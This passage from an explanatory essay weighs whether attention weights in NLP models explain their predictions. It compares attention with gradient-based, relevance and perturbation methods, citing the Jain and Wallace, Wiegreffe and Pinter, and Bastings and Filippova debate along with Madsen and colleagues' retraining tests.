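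A plausible explanation can be enough for readers such as the experts on Epistemonikos, who read the abstract and make their own decision. If the highlights lead an expert to the phrase "randomly assigned", they are useful even if the classifier relied on another phrase. However, the evidence that attention is useful in this way is weak. People preferred its highlights to random ones, but the medical experts gave them low ratings, and LIME helped more with fake reviews.

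Someone who has to justify a decision or decide whether to trust the model needs an explanation in Jain and Wallace's sense, not just a plausible account. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their clinical decisions. A doctor who points to a heatmap for that purpose is telling the patient why the model gave its answer, and that claim can be false even when the highlighted words look sensible.

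Wiegreffe and Pinter also mention a weaker sense of explanation, in which attention makes a model partly transparent because it shows how the model weighted its hidden states. This is true, but it is little use to a reader who sees the weights displayed on words and assumes they apply to the words themselves.

### Why not use a method built for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova complain that papers on attention rarely state who the explanation is for. They find that the implied user is usually a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. They see no reason to use attention for this purpose, since gradients, relevance propagation and word removal were all designed for it. These methods typically cover the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along it.

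"The Elephant in the Interpretability Room" also calls it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could simply use the gradients. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. The practice of reading attention weights began in translation, but even there, a 2019 study cited in the paper found that importance methods matched source words to translated words better than attention did.

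The argument is right about the goal, but a method built to measure importance can still measure it badly. In Madsen and colleagues' retraining tests, attention did better on average than plain gradients. Plain gradients were not the strongest competitor, because they measure how sensitive the output is to a word. Bastings and Filippova distinguish this from how much the word contributed, which gradient times input is meant to measure. But Integrated Gradients, which also measures contribution, sometimes did worse than random in Madsen and colleagues' tests. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method and warn that some are unreliable. A developer who gives up attention still has to test the replacement on the model in question.

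They accept that studying what individual heads do is a legitimate research goal, and that attention could be a useful explanation for other users with other aims. Bibal and colleagues draw a related distinction between explaining a model as a whole and explaining a single decision. For example, a researcher can learn something about BERT in general from a head that links verbs to their objects, but that head doesn't explain to a reader why BERT called one review negative.

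In their review of the debate, Bibal and colleagues give two replies to Bastings and Filippova. The first is that the model learns attention anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as an explanation without extra tools. This is a reason to hope that attention can explain the model's output, but it isn't evidence that it does, and the extra tools require little computation. The second reply, that the debate has led researchers to develop better forms of attention, is stronger because some changes to recurrent models did bring attention closer to gradient scores for the words.

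For users who need plausible explanations, they recommend supervised attention, which can also improve accuracy (from 88.5% to 90.0% in Strout and colleagues' experiment). But supervised attention depends on people knowing which words or sentences matter. That assumption is reasonable for film reviews, but people who can barely tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones can't reliably mark the words that reveal a fake. And once a model has been trained to match people's marks, its agreement with them shows only that the training worked.
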